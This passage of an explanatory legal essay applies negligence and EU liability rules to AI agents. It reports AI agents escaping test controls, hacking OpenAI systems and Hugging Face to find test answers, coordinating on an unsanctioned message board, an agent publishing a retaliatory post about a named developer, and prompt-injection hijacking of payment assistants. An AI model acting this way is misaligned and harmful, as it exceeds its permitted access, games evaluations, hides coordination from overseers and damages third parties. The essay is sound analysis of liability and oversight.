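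Two years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *Hughes v Lord Advocate*. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him severely. The court held the Post Office liable because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child. Since that type of injury was foreseeable, it did not matter that nobody would have expected an explosion to cause it.

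The result can depend on how broadly a judge describes the type of accident. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and a minute or two later a chemical reaction threw the liquid over a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, which would have caused much the same burns. But the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different type of accident, so the worker lost.

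American courts often use the *Restatement of Torts*, in which judges, professors and lawyers summarize the law. Its third edition limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Suppose an adult hands a child a loaded gun. This is careless because the child might shoot someone, so the adult is liable if she does, but not if she drops the gun on her toe.

For the email-and-payment assistant, theft by hijacking is now an obvious risk. An attacker who hides instructions somewhere no tester has tried causes a familiar loss in a new way, as in *Hughes*. The blog post attacking the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh is harder to classify. A developer could easily have foreseen that an agent with a blog would publish something offensive. The developer might reply that retaliation against a named person was a different type of harm, at least before February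 2026, though that argument would be much weaker today.

### When a criminal causes the harm

A crime does not automatically end the responsibility of someone whose carelessness made it possible, though a developer can sometimes avoid liability by arguing that the fraudster or hijacker caused the loss. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay because locking the door was meant to prevent theft. The *Restatement* takes the same approach.

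Liability for harm caused by other people's misconduct can depend on what the defendant knew. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. Intruders had tried to start fires there before, but nobody had told the owners or the police. The House of Lords held that the owners were not liable. If someone had told the owners about the earlier attempts, the neighbours would have had a much better case.

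Hijacking resembles the case of the unlocked door. The developer of an assistant that reads strangers' email knows that some of those strangers will try to steal from its customers, and making the product safe includes protecting customers from them.

Victims have a harder case when the developer's own customers misuse the product deliberately. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe a duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The makers knew that criminals used some of their guns, but the connection between any one maker and any one shooting was too remote, and the makers had little control over the criminals. The developer of an email assistant could make the same argument about fraud, but the argument is weaker the more control the developer keeps. A gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it, whereas the developer of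 a hosted assistant can watch for suspicious activity and close accounts.

Even when the harm was foreseeable, courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, with no injury or damaged property, unless the parties had a special relationship. A customer whose AI assistant overspends might have to rely on a contract or on the card company's refund rules. Even if an agent's unwanted emails were foreseeable, someone who receives 20 of them has probably not suffered anything that negligence law compensates.

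### What each strength of forecast is worth in court

Under *The Wagon Mound*, the kind of harm must have been reasonably foreseeable, and a forecast of that kind of harm is usually enough to show that it was. If researchers have published examples of AI assistants paying strangers after reading a planted instruction, a developer can hardly call that kind of harm unforeseeable.

Harm can be foreseeable without anyone being careless. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, but that alone does not make selling a car negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the street. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground about six times in 30 years, so the club could foresee that it might happen again. The House of Lords held that the risk was too small to require the club to do more.

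This is where the failure rate matters. The American judge Learned Hand put the comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the risk, the fair comparison is between its burden and the loss it would prevent.

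Suppose an agent pays the wrong person in one run out of 10,000, and the average loss is $100. At a million runs a month, customers lose $10,000. Holding every first payment to a new account for a day would prevent 80 per cent of those losses, or $8,000. If the delay costs the developer and its customers $3,000 a month, leaving it out looks careless. If it costs $50,000, the formula supports leaving it out. But if each failure emptied an account of $20,000, the same delay would prevent $1.6 million in losses a month, far more than its $50,000 cost.

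Courts do not usually calculate this precisely, and a developer rarely knows P. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the assistant could still plausibly fail once in 1,000 runs. A victim's statistical expert could tell the court this and ask why the developer treated a short test without failures as proof that failures would be negligible.

Even a very unlikely harm can create liability if preventing it costs almost nothing. The *Wagon Mound* fire also damaged two ships, whose owners sued separately and presented different evidence. This time the judge found that a ship's engineer would have recognised a fire as possible, though very unlikely. The Privy Council held the operators liable because they had no good reason to let the oil escape and could easily have stopped it. By the same reasoning, the extreme unlikelihood of a failure would be a weak defence for a developer that left out a free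 and effective safeguard.

A defendant can be liable for harm without having been able to foresee the particular incident. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), boys from a youth prison were camping on an island under the supervision of three officers, who went to bed. Seven boys escaped, took a yacht and damaged another. The officers could not have predicted which boys would escape or which boat they would damage. The House of Lords held that the government could still be liable, because theft of a nearby boat was a very likely result of an escape from an island.

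A court would therefore examine the developer's decision to release a product that completes a million runs a month, not the random choice of one token in one run. It will probably not ask whether the developer could have known which customer would be harmed. Randomness may still matter to proof, because if nobody can reproduce a failure, the victim may struggle to show that a particular safeguard would have prevented it.

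### Can a machine be too surprising for negligence law?

Some legal scholars think autonomous systems strain these rules. Ryan Calo, in *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018), imagines a hybrid car that its makers allow to experiment with ways to save fuel. The car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery. One night it runs its engine in the garage to charge itself, and the fumes kill everyone in the house. The makers wanted the car to find its own solutions but did not think of this one. Calo worries that the law might hold no one responsible for the deaths.

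Matthew Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), points out that a system may keep learning after its designer releases it. A court could then treat what the system learned from others as a new cause of the harm, for which the designer is not responsible. Courts could reason similarly about agents that keep notes, install add-ons or take instructions from a personality file that a user wrote.

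Arguably, a developer who knows that its product often behaves unexpectedly can foresee that it will do so again, even without knowing how. Under an old rule, the owner of a dog known to bite is liable when it bites again, even if the owner could not have predicted whom or when it would bite. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. On this view, a developer that cannot predict what its agent will do has reason to take more precautions.

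Taken literally, this reply goes too far, because "something unexpected will happen" does not describe a type of harm. If it were enough, every harm an agent caused would be foreseeable, and the limit in *The Wagon Mound* would no longer apply to AI. But the list of tools narrows the possibilities. An agent with a payment card may lose money, and one with an email account may send things it should not. Even Calo's car could start its own engine, and people have known for a century that a running engine in a closed garage can kill. The makers failed to foresee why the car would start the engine, which resembles the unexpected explosion in *Hughes* more than a new type of harm.

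*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a real, much less serious example. Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine, and staff persuaded it to give large discounts. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. After the first trial, anyone could have predicted that customers would talk the agent into losing money, though not that it would order fish.

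The scholars' concern is stronger for agents whose tools can do almost anything, such as a browser or a command line. The list of possible harms is then too long to give much guidance on which precautions to take.

### "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to consider foreseeable misuse before any harm occurs. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The provider has to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use. It also has to test the system before sale against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance, so it has to consider how often the system fails as well as how it fails.

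These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An assistant that answers email and pays bills would probably not be high-risk, but the same assistant sold for sorting job applications probably would be, because employment is one of the eight areas.

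The duties do not yet apply even to high-risk systems, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

How much crime the definition covers is also uncertain. The phrase it defines comes from product safety law, where it usually refers to carelessness, such as a tired worker reaching into a machine. A fraudster's behaviour is just as predictable, and the wording doesn't exclude it. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little of the Act addresses malicious misuse. The Act covers hijacking more clearly, since it requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's behaviour.

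Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties that apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include reasonably foreseeable large-scale harm to public safety. An occasional fraudulent invoice would probably be too small to trigger these duties. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them, and its requirements for preventing misuse go much further than the Act's.

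Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper problem in the Act's assumptions that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that regulators can divide responsibility neatly among the companies involved. An agent can gain new tools after release from developers unknown to the model's maker. A forecast of "foreseeable misuse" made before release may then apply to a different product from the one people use.

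### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that anyone was negligent.

Foreseeability still matters. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and in judging this a court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn after sale, and the foreseeable effects of connecting it to other products. Under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. That wording does not easily cover a customer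 who uses the product to commit a crime.

The preamble's position on unpredictable agents is close to the reply to Calo and Scherer. Under it, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An attacker's part in the harm also does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect, such as a security weakness, contributed to it.

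A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is objective, so a developer cannot rely on the defence just because it did not look for the defect. If other companies' red-teamers could have found the weakness, the defence should fail.

The directive will still be little help with most of the harm in the email-and-payment example, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A family could have a claim if the assistant deleted their photographs, but they would have to rely on another law if it sent their savings to a fraudster.

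### Test results as evidence of what a developer knew

A red-team report that helps protect the public before release can later weaken the developer's legal defence. Suppose testers show in March that a planted email makes the assistant send a login code to a stranger. The developer releases the assistant unchanged in April, and in May a customer loses an account that way. The report would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

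*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) concerned a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the repairs would have cost a few dollars per car. Because of those tests, the plaintiffs could claim that Ford knowingly sold a dangerous car, not just that it designed one badly. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which a judge reduced to $3.5 million.

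Lawsuits against AI companies already make the same kind of argument. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a case alleging that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings. The case concerns a chatbot, not an agent, and Florida still has to prove its claims.

Testing less, or keeping fewer records, would be a poor legal strategy for a developer worried about liability. Under the *Restatement* on product liability, sellers are expected to carry out reasonable tests before sale and are treated as knowing whatever those tests would have revealed. A developer that skips red-teaming would therefore face much the same claim, with no evidence that it had tried to be careful. Under the new European directive, courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence,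 and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

Still, companies have an incentive to avoid tests that could bring bad news. "Reasonable" testing is a vague standard, and a company may prefer arguing about what a test would have shown to having a record of what it did show. American courts usually don't allow repairs made after an accident as evidence of negligence, so that companies aren't discouraged from making them. The rule doesn't cover warnings a company received before the accident.

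The developer's response to a finding probably matters more than the finding itself. If the developer can show that it fixed the weakness, retested the assistant, capped payments and set a threshold for stopping the release, the same report becomes evidence of care. A clean test also helps if it was relevant. If a customer lost an account to a hostile email, three thousand harmless runs without such an email would be almost irrelevant.

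### Agents that left their test environment

In the summer of 2026, warnings of this kind emerged while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were mostly trying to find answers to the test.

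The test encouraged this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there during the incident came from those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes the result as a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

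OpenAI had several warnings before the breach. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents knocked the shared service offline. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests, and the agents got into Hugging Face within days.

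On 26 August, OpenAI published a blog post saying that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, and a technical report saying that they "could have". "Should" comes close to conceding that a careful company would have responded, whereas "could" means only that an earlier response was possible.

The exact course of the attack was hard to foresee, since the agents used previously unknown flaws. But after late May, OpenAI had evidence that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, and it knew they were skilled at hacking. Under the reasoning in *Hughes*, an attack on an outside system looks like a foreseeable type of harm from then on. OpenAI's best defense may be to argue, as the defendant successfully did in *Doughty*, that this was a different sort of event, since hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company is unlike one agent fetching a file. The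 people who led the response in early July also did not understand what the message board meant, though a court might ask why the team that saw it in May had not told them.

The comparison of precautions looks worse for OpenAI. It was already using a system elsewhere to monitor its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. OpenAI removed some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, but that does not explain the missing monitoring, which would not have changed the models' abilities.

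### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It rejects the idea of "rogue" machines running amok and alleges that OpenAI was "well aware" that the models "do not behave predictably". The state thus treats the models' unpredictability as a reason to hold OpenAI responsible, as critics of Calo's argument would.

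The complaint relies on a pattern of incidents as well as a single attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other alleged targets, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Incidents before July could help show what OpenAI knew. Any that it discovered only later would help show that the danger continues, but could not have served as a warning in June.

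In both sides' accounts, the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it, but the accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI's technical report says that an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to evidence connecting its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July, and that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face.

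California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, so the court may never apply the negligence rules. A company can break the competition law by misleading the public, even unintentionally. The state could therefore win that part of the case by showing that OpenAI's assurances about secure testing were misleading, even if no one could have foreseen the attack. Knowledge of the danger may matter more to the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court required proof that companies had known of the danger of lead paint when they promoted it for use in homes.

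The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of any profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. The penalties would total only $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but they could be far higher if it counted every customer who read a misleading assurance. The orders may matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

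OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (quoted in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, The News International, 2026).

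OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some support, as Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. But in a negligence case, it would be a weak defence that other laboratories had failed in the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs had none either, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A problem is also easier to foresee when every laboratory has identified it, although Anthropic and Meta announced their cases only after the Hugging Face attack.

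No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, less than three weeks after the filing, so the state's claims remain allegations. The claims also concern experimental models in a test, not a product OpenAI had released. The main model was for internal research only. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale to the public, but the copies in the test ran with reduced safeguards.

That difference may put the incident outside some of the laws that cover released products. The EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model. The Product Liability Directive also applies only to products placed on the market or put into service. Ordinary negligence law has no such limit, so a company testing a machine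 owes strangers the same reasonable care as a company selling one.
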